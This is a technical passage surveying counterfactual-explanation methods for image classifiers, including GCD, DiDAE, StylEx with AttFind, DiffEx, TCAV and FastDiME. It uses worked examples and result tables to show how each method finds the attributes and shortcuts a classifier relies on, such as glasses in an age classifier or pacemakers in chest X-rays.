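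$$H = \nabla_z^2\bigl(p_f(z) + \lambda\,p_s(z)\bigr)$$

The eigenvectors of this table are 512 perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. Sobieski and Biecek sort the eigenvectors by the absolute value of their eigenvalues and call those with the largest values h-directions.

A direction with high curvature may not give a useful edit. Suppose the loss near the source depends on three coordinates as 2 − *a* + 4*b*² − 3*c*². At the origin, the loss falls fastest as *a* increases. The Hessian's eigenvalues along *a*, *b* and *c* are 0, 8 and −6, so *b* ranks first, even though moving along *b* raises the loss both ways. Moving along *c* by 1 in either direction lowers the loss from 2 to −1. An eigenvector's sign is also arbitrary, so an analyst should try each h-direction both ways and judge it by its measured flip rate.

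There are two more reasons not to rely heavily on the ranking. The distance term curves upwards around the source image, so a large eigenvalue may mean only that the picture changes quickly along that direction. The 512-by-512 Hessian also has 131,328 distinct entries, far more than the 8,192 samples can determine, so its details depend partly on the proxy's design. Neither problem affects the flip rates, which come from the real classifier.

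| Task | g-direction | Best h-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Age, CelebA-HQ | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Smile, CelebA-HQ | 97.5% | 91.4% |
| Age, CelebA | 96.0% | 91.2% |
| Smile, CelebA | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Pleural effusion | 91.1% | 86.3% |
| Lung opacity | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| Support devices | 89.4% | 78.7% |
| Lung lesion | 74.7% | 55.2% |
| Atelectasis | 78.3% | 99.2% |

Flip rates usually fall from one h-direction to the next. They decline gradually for age on CelebA-HQ and smiling on CelebA. In the other two face tasks they swing between high and low values but tend downwards, and on the X-rays they stay roughly constant. The three most effective h-directions for smiling on CelebA-HQ flipped 91.4, 78.1 and 72.7 percent of faces. The remaining twelve were weaker individually, but when Sobieski and Biecek tried all twelve on every face and kept the edit with the lowest loss, they flipped 94.1 percent.

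The exception is atelectasis, where the fourth h-direction did much better than the g-direction. The best h-direction flipped 99.2 percent of decisions, compared with 78.3 percent for the g-direction. So the gradient at one source image doesn't always give the best direction, and a better one may exist when a g-direction has a low flip rate.

The h-directions produce visibly different edits. For smiling, they change the cheeks and mouth in different ways, and for age, they differ in how they change skin tone, the eyes and the type of glasses. On the face datasets, the average LPIPS distance between edits along different h-directions was 0.19 to 0.32. The images therefore differ, but being at right angles in latent space doesn't ensure that each direction changes a separate attribute.

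### Five source images, five different edits

The effect of a direction found from one photograph might depend on which photograph was used. Sobieski and Biecek therefore repeated the search with five arbitrary source images, training a new proxy for each, and tested each g-direction on 128 images. For age on CelebA-HQ, the flip rate averaged 96.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The other three face tasks had averages between 95.1 and 95.8 percent, with similarly small deviations.

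The edits varied more. All five age directions changed the skin, but they affected the eyes and chin differently. Sobieski and Biecek treat this as a useful source of variety, but it also limits what can be concluded from one direction. If at least five directions can each flip the classifier's decision on nearly every image in the dataset, none of them can be the only reason for its decisions. An analyst who had used only one source image might have reported the changes it produced around the eyes and chin as the classifier's rule for age.

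The directions may differ because the classifier uses many signs of age and each direction changes a different mixture of them. Alternatively, they may share one change that affects the classifier's output and differ only in parts that the classifier ignores.

The second case can easily arise with a linear classifier. Let *w* be the direction along which the score changes fastest, and let *u* be a direction at right angles to *w*, which changes the picture but not the score. The directions 0.7*w* + 0.714*u* and 0.7*w* − 0.714*u* both have length 1 and are almost at right angles to each other. Reaching the threshold along either one takes a step only 1.43 times as long as along *w*, so both could flip nearly every image within the permitted range. A viewer would see two quite different edits, but they would differ only along *u*, which doesn't affect the score.

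Averaging the two directions cancels *u* and leaves *w*. An analyst with several g-directions can average them too, and check whether the result flips the classifier's decisions with shorter steps and fewer visible changes. If it does, much of the variety among the directions was probably irrelevant. Sobieski and Biecek don't report this test or the angles between their five directions, so their results fit both explanations.

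### Replacing the classifier with a linear probe

GCD trains its proxy on thousands of altered versions of one photograph. The linear approximation in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, mentioned earlier, covers a whole dataset instead. The method, called DiDAE, has four stages:

1. Use a foundation model as the encoder, without changing its weights. A foundation model is a large network, trained on broad data, that people reuse for many tasks. For faces, DiDAE uses CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. A diffusion decoder learns to turn the model's latent vectors back into images.
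2. Query the classifier on a set of images, and fit a vector *w* so that *w*·*z* approximates its score. This linear approximation is called a probe.
3. Choose a direction *v* from a list. With labelled attributes, the list consists of perpendicular directions whose coordinates match the labels as closely as possible. Without labels, it consists of the directions in which the latent vectors vary most.
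4. Calculate the step along *v* and decode the result.

Setting the probe's score after the step, *w*·*z* + α(*w*·*v*), equal to −*w*·*z* gives

$$\alpha = \frac{-2\,(w \cdot z)}{w \cdot v}$$

If the score is 1.5 and *w*·*v* is 0.5, the step is −6, twice as long as needed to reach the threshold, and the new score is −1.5.

Fitting the probe requires one query per image and no generated images. However, correlations between attributes in the dataset can distort the probe. Suppose a classifier responds to wrinkles, and the foundation model represents wrinkles poorly but grey hair well. Because the two often occur together, the probe may give weight to grey hair even if the classifier ignores it. GCD perturbs the latent code at random, so its proxy depends less on such correlations, although the generator may still change several attributes at once.

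### How far the probe's flips carry over

On one graphics processor, DiDAE produced about 12 counterfactual faces a second, while DiME, ACE and SCE (the gradient-based method of Bender and colleagues) took 50 seconds or more per face. The evaluation used two datasets, each with a planted shortcut. In CelebA-Blond, the classifier should recognise blond hair, but gender predicts the label in 98 percent of the training images. In Square, a set of artificial pictures, the brightness of the background predicts the brightness of a small square.

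In the success rates below, a flip counts only if a second network, trained separately to copy the classifier, also changes its decision. This is meant to exclude adversarial examples.

| Classifier | DiDAE | DiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Blond, separate network | 42.0% | 20.0% | 26.5% | 92.0% |
| CelebA-Blond, linear classifier on CLIP | 49.0% | 10.5% | 11.5% | – |
| Square, separate network | 17.5% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |

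DiDAE beat DiME and ACE, but SCE was about twice as successful as DiDAE on both separate networks. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* gives no figure for how closely the probe matches the classifier's scores, so the table doesn't show how many failures come from a poor match.

The linear classifier on CLIP makes it possible to examine the other source of failure. It is already linear in the latent space, so the formula needs no approximation and reverses its score exactly for every latent vector. Yet only 49 percent of the finished images passed. Some of the failed images may have flipped the classifier and failed only the test with the second network. In the rest, the change must have been lost between the edited vector and the finished image. The paper suggests this happens because the inversion process loses detail and some edits move the vector outside the region the decoder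 can draw.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) measure this more directly in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, using an extended version of DiDAE. They tested a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats partly by a planted shortcut, the jet of water. Edits along the water-jet direction flipped the probe in 444 cases. Only 109 of these also flipped the real classifier on the decoded image, and in 92 of those the intended change was still present when the foundation model re-encoded the image. Another direction flipped the probe 309 times, but only 4 of those edits passed both checks. These losses combine errors in the probe and the decoder, and they are reason enough to count only flips of the real classifier on finished images, as GCD does.

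The extended version also drops the exact reversal. It records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate in a validation set and moves the image to whichever limit lies towards the probe's boundary. Suppose the coordinate along *v* runs from −3 to 3 in real images, and the image in the example above has a value of 1 and a score of 1.5. Exact reversal would move it to −5, where there are no real images. The extended version stops at −3, where the probe's score is −0.5, which is enough for a flip. An image that starts further from the boundary may reach the limit without crossing the boundary, in which case the edit fails.

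With this rule, the success rate for the separate networks rose to 58.9 percent on CelebA-Blond and 81.9 percent on Square. Bender and colleagues had also switched to a more accurate inversion method, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the new step.

### The objection to a single direction

Bender and colleagues argue that methods such as GCD can't separate the features a classifier uses. The direction that lowers the score fastest runs at right angles to the decision boundary. If the classifier responds to both hair colour and gender, that direction changes both at once.

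Their experiments are weak evidence against GCD in particular, because they didn't test GCD itself. They represented GCD, TiME and similar methods with an ordinary diffusion autoencoder that used one direction and a fixed step. This substitute flipped none of the classifier's predictions on Square, and it scored zero for diversity because its two attempts at each image were identical. GCD wouldn't necessarily have either problem, because it chooses a separate step for each image and can offer several edits by using h-directions or more source images.

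The geometric argument is harder to answer, because using more source images produces more mixtures of features. The h-directions are at right angles to each other, but the axes of the latent space need not correspond to anything a person would name. A g-direction can show that a certain combination of changes flips the classifier's decision, but separating hair colour from gender requires directions that change one without the other.

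## Finding separate attributes that can be named

A single direction that flips the classifier's decision can change several features at once, such as hair colour and gender. To separate them, an analyst can search a generator for coordinates that each change one feature and name them afterwards, or start from a list of named attributes and measure how each affects the classifier.

### GANalyze and progressive exaggeration

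Directions that mix several features are older than GCD. Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, wanted to see what makes a picture memorable. They took a network *A* that predicts memorability and looked for one latent direction θ along which its score rises, by minimising the average of

$$\bigl[A(G(z + \alpha\theta)) - \bigl(A(G(z)) + \alpha\bigr)\bigr]^2$$

over many random latent vectors *z* and steps α. A step of 0.1 should therefore raise the predicted memorability by 0.1. As the step grew, the main object became larger, rounder and more central, and the picture became brighter, more colourful and less cluttered. People playing a memory game also recognised the pictures more often, so the changes affected human memory and not only the predictor.

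In separate regressions, object size, brightness, centring, shape and colourfulness each predicted whether people remembered a picture. But all five rise along the same direction, so an effect attributed to one may belong to another. GANalyze also edits only pictures that its own GAN generated. A follow-up, *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022), looks for several directions instead of one.

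Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, trained a generator to redraw an image so that the classifier's output moves step by step from one class to the other. They call this a local method, and it has no fixed direction, but it mixes features in the same way. In one experiment, they trained a smile classifier on photographs in which every smiling face was male. When they pushed images towards "not smiling", the face's gender, as measured by a separate classifier, changed in 35 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for a smile classifier trained on balanced data.

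Annotators usually missed the change in gender. When asked whether only the smile was changing or both the smile and the gender, they chose "smile and gender" for only 12.5 percent of the biased classifier's images. Singla and colleagues suggest that this was because the changes were subtle and spread over large parts of the face. The bias is much easier to see next to the balanced classifier's images, but an auditor wouldn't normally have a balanced classifier to compare with.

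### A generator trained for one classifier

StylEx, the system from *Explaining in Style*, changes one attribute at a time. It uses the style coordinates of StyleGAN2 because earlier research found that a single coordinate often controls a single recognisable property. But ordinary StyleGAN2 training doesn't involve the classifier, so the coordinates may leave out features that affect its decision. StylEx therefore trains a new generator for each classifier.

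During training, an encoder turns an image *x* into a latent vector, and StylEx appends the classifier's output for that image, *C*(*x*), to the vector. Linear layers convert the result into style coordinates, from which the generator draws a new image *x′*. The training loss has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}$$

The first is the usual GAN loss, which favours realistic images. The second is a standard StyleGAN2 penalty that keeps the generator's behaviour smooth. The third compares *x′* with *x* in three ways: pixel by pixel, by LPIPS, and by the encoder's vectors for the two images. The last part compares the classifier's outputs:

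$$L_{\text{cls}} = D_{KL}\bigl[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\bigr]$$

*D_KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the classifier gives a leaf a 90 percent probability of being sick. The loss is 0 if the regenerated leaf also gets 90 percent, but 1.76 if it gets 10 percent, so training pushes the generator to keep the spots that made the leaf look sick.

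This loss trains the generator to close the reconstruction gap. A small gap is then weaker evidence that the encoder has captured the relevant features, because the generator also receives the classifier's output directly. Training also requires white-box access, since the gradient of the last term must pass back through the classifier.

### AttFind, round by round

Once the generator is ready, an algorithm called AttFind looks for the style coordinates that move the score. It needs only the classifier's scores, and it runs separately for each target class:

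1. Take a set of images that the classifier doesn't assign to the target class, such as young faces when the target is "old".
2. For each coordinate, regenerate every image twice, once with the coordinate raised and once with it lowered, and record how much the target class's score changes.
3. Average the changes over all the images, separately for raising and lowering.
4. Set aside any coordinate for which both averages are positive.
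5. Add the coordinate and shift with the highest average to the list.
6. Remove the images on which this shift raised the score by more than a threshold *t*. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list is long enough.

The numbers in the following example are invented. The target is "old", the threshold *t* is 1, and the set contains four young faces:

| Coordinate and shift | Face A | Face B | Face C | Face D | Average |
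|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, raised | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 1, lowered | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2, raised | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2, lowered | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 3, raised | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 3, lowered | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 4, raised | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4, lowered | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Raising coordinate 4 increases the score most on average, but lowering it also increases the score on average, so AttFind skips it. Raising coordinate 1 has the next highest average, 1.1, so AttFind adds it to the list. This change raises the scores of faces A and B by more than 1, so AttFind removes both from the set. On the remaining faces, C and D, coordinate 3 averages 1.3 and coordinate 2 only 0.3. AttFind therefore adds coordinate 3 to the list, even though coordinate 2 ranked above it in the first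 round. It then removes faces C and D from the set, and the search ends.

The list is a short set of attributes that covers the images, and it can omit attributes that the classifier uses. Coordinate 2 added more than 1 to two of the scores, but it is not on the list. Coordinate 4 may also affect the classifier. A leaf classifier might label both very pale and very dark leaves "sick", and AttFind would discard a coordinate that runs from pale to dark. Averaging also hides some effects. If raising a coordinate makes the classifier rate half the faces as older and the other half as younger by the same amount, the average effect is zero.

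With 1,000 coordinates and 200 photographs, AttFind needs to generate 400,000 images. At 250 passes per image, a diffusion autoencoder would need 100 million passes, so this kind of search suits a GAN much better.

StylEx can explain a single image by ranking the attributes by their separate effects on it, as in the earlier age classifier example. It can also add attributes one at a time, choosing the most effective one each time, until the classifier's decision flips. For one image of a sick leaf, three changes that each had a small effect flipped the decision when combined.

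### How many attributes a flip takes

To test whether these attributes are enough to flip the classifier's label, *Explaining in Style* changes up to ten of them together and counts how many of 1,000 random images get a different label. It compares three methods. The first, by Wu and colleagues, uses an ordinary StyleGAN2 and picks the coordinates whose values differ most between images with different labels. The second applies AttFind to an ordinary StyleGAN2, and the third is the full StylEx.

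| Classifier | Label differences, ordinary StyleGAN2 | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | Full StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Sick and healthy leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

On faces, most of the gain comes from AttFind. For age, it raises the flip rate from 16.9 to 93.0 percent without any special training. A coordinate can differ a lot between young and old faces and still have little effect on the classifier, so it is better to choose coordinates by changing each one and measuring the classifier's score than by their correlation with the labels.

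The retina classifier detects diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Without classifier-specific training, the generator produced only images that the classifier labelled healthy. The generator had learned to draw retinas but not the small signs of this disease, so no change to its coordinates could flip a decision. The zero therefore results from the generator's failure, and it doesn't show that the classifier ignores visible features. A reconstruction check would have exposed the problem, because the classifier would have labelled the reconstructions of diseased retinas healthy.

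The same problem can affect GCD, whose autoencoder is trained without the classifier. This might be one reason GCD flipped fewer decisions about lung lesions than about larger findings, though this is only a guess.

The 100 percent figure should also be treated with some caution. The experiment removes the classifier's output and the classifier loss together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. A generator trained on the classifier's gradients could also learn to add patterns that change the score but are invisible to people. The top retinal attributes match known signs of the disease, which is some evidence against this, but the user study didn't include retinas.

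Cats and dogs are difficult for another reason. They differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes flips the classifier's decision on only a quarter of the images, and it takes 40 to flip it on 94 percent. Few people could keep 40 attributes in mind, so separate attributes give a short explanation only when a few of them can change the decision.

### Whether people can tell the attributes apart

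In the first part of the StylEx user study, each participant saw two animations of one attribute changing, then picked which of two other animations showed the same attribute. Guessing would be right half the time. With the top six attributes for each classifier, participants were correct 98.3 percent of the time for age, 96 percent for gender, 93.3 percent for cats and dogs, and 91.6 percent for leaves. With the coordinates Wu and colleagues' method selected, accuracy ranged from 65 percent for cats and dogs to 91 percent for leaves.

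A second group described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, all the descriptions shared a word. This was true of fewer than half of Wu and colleagues' coordinates.

These are good results for recognisability, but they don't show that each coordinate changes only one thing. If a coordinate added glasses and also made the skin slightly paler, people could still match its animations. They would probably all write "glasses", because they were asked for only the most prominent change. But the paler skin might be what changed the score, so the analyst needs to test separately for entanglement before reporting "glasses" as the cause.

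### DiffEx: starting from a list of words

StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier and a person to name what it finds. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, avoid both with DiffEx, which starts from names and uses an existing text-to-image model to draw them:

1. Give a vision-language model, which accepts pictures and text together, a few example images, a description of the task and some sample answers. It returns a hierarchical list of attributes. For birds, "beak" leads to "beak colour" and "beak shape", and "beak shape" to "hooked", "curved" and so on.
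2. Apply each top-level attribute to a set of images with an editing tool. Kazimi and colleagues use LEDITS++ with the image model Stable Diffusion XL.
3. Score the edited images with the classifier, and keep the few attributes with the largest effect, provided they exceed a threshold.
4. Try the more specific attributes under each of these, and keep only those with a larger effect than the attribute above them. Continue down the hierarchy.

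DiffEx never trains on the classifier or uses its gradients, so black-box access is enough. In the version published at the CVPR conference in 2025, Kazimi and colleagues measure the effect of an attribute *s* as

$$I(s) = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(g(x_i, s)) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(x_i)\right|$$

where *C* is the classifier's score and *g* makes the edit. This is the size of the average change. The 2024 version instead defines influence as the average size of the change, which can give a very different number. Suppose that adding make-up raises the "young" score by 2 on half the faces and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average change is 0, but the average size of the change is 2. A classifier that treats two groups in opposite ways would therefore show no effect under the published formula.

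The search can also miss a specific attribute when the general one above it has little effect. If editing "headwear" usually adds a hat that barely changes the score, DiffEx drops the whole branch and never tests a hairband, even if adding one would change the score a lot.

For an age classifier, make-up, fuller lips and hairbands were associated with younger predictions, and glasses and facial hair with older ones. Predicted ages were much higher for faces with a Balbo beard, which has no sideburns, than for faces with a full beard. Some attributes mattered mainly in combination. Changing the lip colour or the eye make-up alone had little effect, but changing both considerably lowered the predicted age of one face.

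Because text-to-image models can draw whole scenes, Kazimi and colleagues also explained classifiers of food, clothing and places. Removing caviar or a plate decoration made a meal look more like fast food, and adding a tractor or a dirt road made a place look more rural. They also found a likely bias in a classifier of cats and dogs, since adding a collar made it much more likely to label the animal a dog. They suggest that collars were more common on dogs than on cats in the training photographs. A named result like this is easy to check with real photographs, for example of cats with and without collars.

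### What the comparison with StylEx shows

Kazimi and colleagues conclude that DiffEx finds a much wider range of attributes than StylEx. They list ten attributes for each of six subjects for DiffEx, while their lists for StylEx have between three and eight. But the StylEx lists contain the attributes mentioned in the StylEx paper, which explained different classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show which method finds more of the attributes that a given classifier uses. DiffEx also draws its candidates from a long list of words, so it can easily produce more names.

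Kazimi and colleagues also asked 35 people to choose, from four options, the attribute that best explained an edited picture of a bird. Participants chose correctly in 88.4 percent of cases with DiffEx, 76.5 percent with StylEx and 53 percent with Grad-CAM heatmaps. DiffEx users saw the name of the attribute beside the picture, while StylEx users saw only the picture, so the label rather than clearer edits may explain the difference between those two methods.

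In Kazimi and colleagues' other study, 50 people rated each edit from one to five on how well it showed the intended attribute and how well it avoided changing anything else. The average ratings for showing the attribute were 3.4 for birds and 3.7 for faces, and both averaged 3.2 for avoiding other changes. They take the ratings as evidence that the edits keep unrelated changes small, but 3.2 out of 5 is weak support. They also acknowledge that an edit may change several things at once, and that the extra changes may affect the score.

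### What a search by name can miss

The explanation can only include attributes on the list. Kazimi and colleagues recognise this limit, especially for specialised subjects. Their vision-language model generates features that people usually mention, such as beards and glasses for faces, but an auditor often wants to find a feature that nobody expected. A list for chest X-rays would probably include the size of the heart but not the noise pattern of one hospital's scanner.

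GANalyze is an example of what a search can find when it doesn't start from named attributes. Goetschalckx and colleagues report that earlier research on memorability had concentrated on what a picture shows, such as people or trees. Their direction drew attention to object size, roundness and colourfulness, which that research had overlooked, so a list of candidate attributes compiled from it would have left them out.

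Some features have no convenient name, such as a slight change in skin texture combined with softer light. StylEx can include such a feature if its generator has a coordinate for it, but people may disagree about what to call it. DiDAE, the linear-probe method described earlier, can work with or without named attributes.

The edit for a listed attribute may not work. If the image model can't draw a macular hole, adding "macular hole" won't change the score as a real one would. Participants rated the edits only for birds and faces, so the retinal edits haven't been checked this way. For X-rays and skin photographs, Kazimi and colleagues show images in which DiffEx removed chest drains, pacemakers and ruler markings about as well as a diffusion model trained on medical images. This is encouraging, but it only compares examples, and removing a pacemaker may be easier than drawing a realistic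 lesion.

An analyst can estimate how much the named attributes leave out by applying all the named edits together and comparing their flip rate with that of a g-direction, at a similar distance from the original images. If the named edits flip 30 percent of the images and the g-direction flips 95 percent, either the list is missing features that matter to the classifier or the editor renders the named attributes badly.

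### TCAV: measuring a concept that a person has chosen

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how sensitive a classifier is to a concept that a person chooses. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defines the concept by example images instead of words, so the analyst can test something that is easier to show than to describe. TCAV doesn't need a generator, but it needs white-box access to the classifier.

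To test whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier, the analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the classifier and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, *v*, is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

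Let *a*(*x*) be the layer's activations for a zebra photograph *x*, and let *h* be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra score. The sensitivity to stripes is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

*S* is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive, so if *S* is positive for 80 of 100 photographs, the score is 0.8.

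Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They accept a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. At one layer, this test correctly rejected "dotted" for zebras despite its high score.

The TCAV score measures how often a concept raises the class score, but not by how much. Suppose the class score's sensitivity to one concept is 0.01 on each of ten photographs, and its sensitivity to another is 3 on five of them and −0.1 on the other five. The first concept scores 1 and the second scores 0.5, although the second can change the class score far more. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take the size into account. The sensitivity is also a gradient, so it describes the effect of a tiny change and doesn't show whether adding a concept such as stripes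 would change any of the classifier's decisions.

TCAV did well in a test where the right answer was known. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The captions were always correct for one network and less reliable for the others. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each had relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52 percent of the time. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

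Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. This was consistent with the model often labelling grade 1 cases as grade 2, and the doctor they consulted wanted the model to give that sign less weight. They had to know in advance which signs to test, whereas StylEx found its retinal attributes without being given any.

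A concept defined by example images can also include other attributes that those images share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs often wear suits. Similarly, if most people in the examples for "elderly" wear glasses, a high TCAV score for "elderly" may partly measure the classifier's response to glasses.

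## Reading a direction: learned features and shortcuts

An analyst who uses TCAV or a list of attribute names knows from the start which feature they are testing. A direction found from the classifier's scores has no name, so somebody has to look at the edited images and work out what changed. This is easy to get wrong because a few striking images can suggest a meaning that the rest don't support.

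### From edited pictures to a claim that can fail

The reading takes four steps:

1. Compare before-and-after pairs from many inputs, drawn at random from both starting classes. The "before" image should be the regenerated photograph, so that changes made by encoding don't look like part of the edit.
2. Average the pixel differences over all the pairs.
3. Have several people describe the change without seeing each other's answers.
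4. Turn the shared description into a hypothesis, and state what result would refute it.

For the second step, Sobieski and Biecek averaged the absolute difference between each original image and its counterfactual. The resulting map for the smile direction was brightest around the lips and teeth, as one would hope. The map for the age direction was brightest around the eyebrows, the mouth and the left side of the chin.

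These maps work only if the same features are in the same place in every photograph, as in aligned portraits. They also can't distinguish a large change on a few faces from a small change on all of them. A region that changes by 60 brightness levels on one face in ten has the same average change, 6 levels, as a region that changes by 6 levels on every face. Absolute differences don't show whether a region became lighter or darker, so it helps to make a second map of the signed differences. A region can also change a lot without affecting the score.

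The third step tests what *Explaining in Style* calls visual coherence. A coordinate is easy to understand after a few examples if it dilates a cat's pupils in every picture, but much harder if it dilates the pupils in some pictures and shortens the ears in others. In the StylEx user study, only two attributes had the same most common word in their descriptions, so people mostly saw different things in different attributes.

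Such a study would be more useful for an audit if participants listed everything that changes between the images, because the annotators in Singla and colleagues' experiment mostly missed the shift in gender that came with the smile. Participants should also see some pairs made with random directions that barely change the score. If they describe those edits as ageing as often as they do for the real direction, their descriptions are little evidence that the real direction represents ageing.

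A good hypothesis names the change, the inputs and the expected effect. An example is "Adding a moustache to a clean-shaven man, with nothing else changed, raises the 'old' score for at least 80 percent of the men in the test set", which a result of 30 percent would refute. "The classifier looks at the mouth" is a poor hypothesis, because almost any result would fit it.

### When a direction has no single visible meaning

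Sobieski and Biecek's age direction is hard to interpret. It flips nearly every decision, yet it changed the skin and mouth on one woman and mainly the upper lip on two men. The averaged map also includes the eyebrows and chin, which Sobieski and Biecek don't mention for any of the three faces. The direction affects the score globally, but nobody has found one visible change that it makes in every image.

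This is possible because the generator isn't linear. Adding the same 512 numbers to two semantic codes can change the two pictures in quite different ways, depending on where each code starts. There are at least three explanations for what happens with the age direction:

- The classifier uses several features, and the direction changes all of them. Each face shows the ones it has room to show.
- The classifier uses one feature that looks different on different faces. Rougher skin around the mouth might appear as wrinkles on a woman and as stubble on a man.
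- The classifier uses only part of the change, and the generator adds the rest because those features occurred together in its training portraits.

The explanations make different predictions, so an analyst can often tell them apart. Suppose an edit changes a man's skin and upper lip, and his "young" score falls by 3.0. The analyst restores the original upper lip, and the score is still 2.9 below where it started. Restoring only the skin leaves it just 0.2 below. The skin then accounts for nearly all of the effect, and the lip probably came from the generator. If restoring either part had removed about half of the effect, the classifier would seem to use both. (Pasting part of one picture into another can leave visible seams, which may affect the score too.)

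If the second explanation is right, people should agree on a description within each group when the analyst sorts the pairs into men with facial hair, men without it and women, even though they disagree overall. If they still disagree, the analyst can split the groups further. Each extra split makes it easier to find a pattern by chance, so the analyst should then check any pattern on new photographs.

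On the available evidence, the moustache is only one candidate explanation. Changes to the skin are a slightly better one, because all five age directions that Sobieski and Biecek found from different source images changed the skin in some way. Calling this one "the moustache direction" would suggest a simple rule that the pictures don't support. An accurate description would include the flip rate, the changes seen and how often each occurred, and a statement that no single feature explains them all.

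### Glasses and the age classifier

The top attribute that StylEx found for its age classifier is much easier to name, since everyone who described it used the word "glasses". But glasses don't make anyone older, so a rise in the "old" score when they're added is evidence only about the classifier.

The classifier probably behaves this way because older people wore glasses more often in its training photographs. For example, suppose half of the people in a training set are old, and 40 percent of the old people and 10 percent of the young people wear glasses. Then 80 percent of the people with glasses are old. A network that raises the "old" score when it detects glasses will make fewer mistakes on these photographs, even though it has learned nothing about ageing.

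The edit shows that this classifier's score changes when glasses appear, provided that nothing else in the edited picture caused the change. It doesn't show that glasses were more common among old people in the dataset. Even if they were, that wouldn't show that the network learned to use glasses, because another network trained on the same photographs might rely on wrinkles and ignore glasses. *Explaining in Style* likewise aims to explain what classifiers learn rather than the true label, and it warns that a changed output may reflect a bias from training.

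If the classifier is supposed to judge age, glasses are a shortcut, because they predict the label without being part of what the label means. Wrinkles are a more legitimate sign, since ageing causes them. The edit looks equally convincing in both cases, so you need to know the subject to decide which features are legitimate.

### Testing a shortcut that someone already suspects

Researchers have measured shortcuts most carefully when they knew in advance what to look for. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) tests features such as pacemakers, which are common in X-rays of people with heart disease, so a classifier may learn to detect the pacemaker instead of the disease.

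The FastDiME method adds or removes the suspected feature in each image separately. The gradients that guide the edit come from a second classifier trained to recognise pacemakers, not from the classifier being examined. A mask limits the changes to a small area. FastDiME took 46 minutes to edit 1,000 faces, compared with just over 12 hours for DiME, the method it builds on.

To check that the test works, Weng and colleagues trained three classifiers for each task. In the three training sets, 100, 75 or 50 percent of the images with the target label also had the shortcut, and the last set was fully balanced. They then edited the shortcut in a balanced set of test images and measured how far each prediction moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average absolute changes were:

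| Label | Suspected shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Pneumothorax (air around a lung) | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler markings | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The classifiers trained on more biased data responded more strongly in every row, but the balanced classifiers responded too. An auditor who measured a change of 0.12 for pacemakers therefore couldn't conclude that the classifier relied on them.

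Signed changes distinguish the classifiers more clearly than absolute changes. For the most biased heart classifier, removing a pacemaker lowered the prediction by 0.40 on average, and adding one raised it by 0.26. For the balanced classifier, both averages were within 0.02 of zero because the individual changes mostly cancelled out. With 75 percent bias, removing a pacemaker lowered the prediction by 0.14, which is easy to distinguish from the balanced result. The absolute changes for these two classifiers, 0.15 and 0.12, are harder to tell apart.

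The sign of the change in prediction can also help reveal problems with the edits. For the balanced age classifier, removing a smile and adding one moved the average prediction in the same direction, by 0.09 and 0.04. If the classifier relied on smiles, the two edits should have opposite effects, so the editing probably changed something else as well. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their generator can alter more than the intended feature, including signs of the disease.

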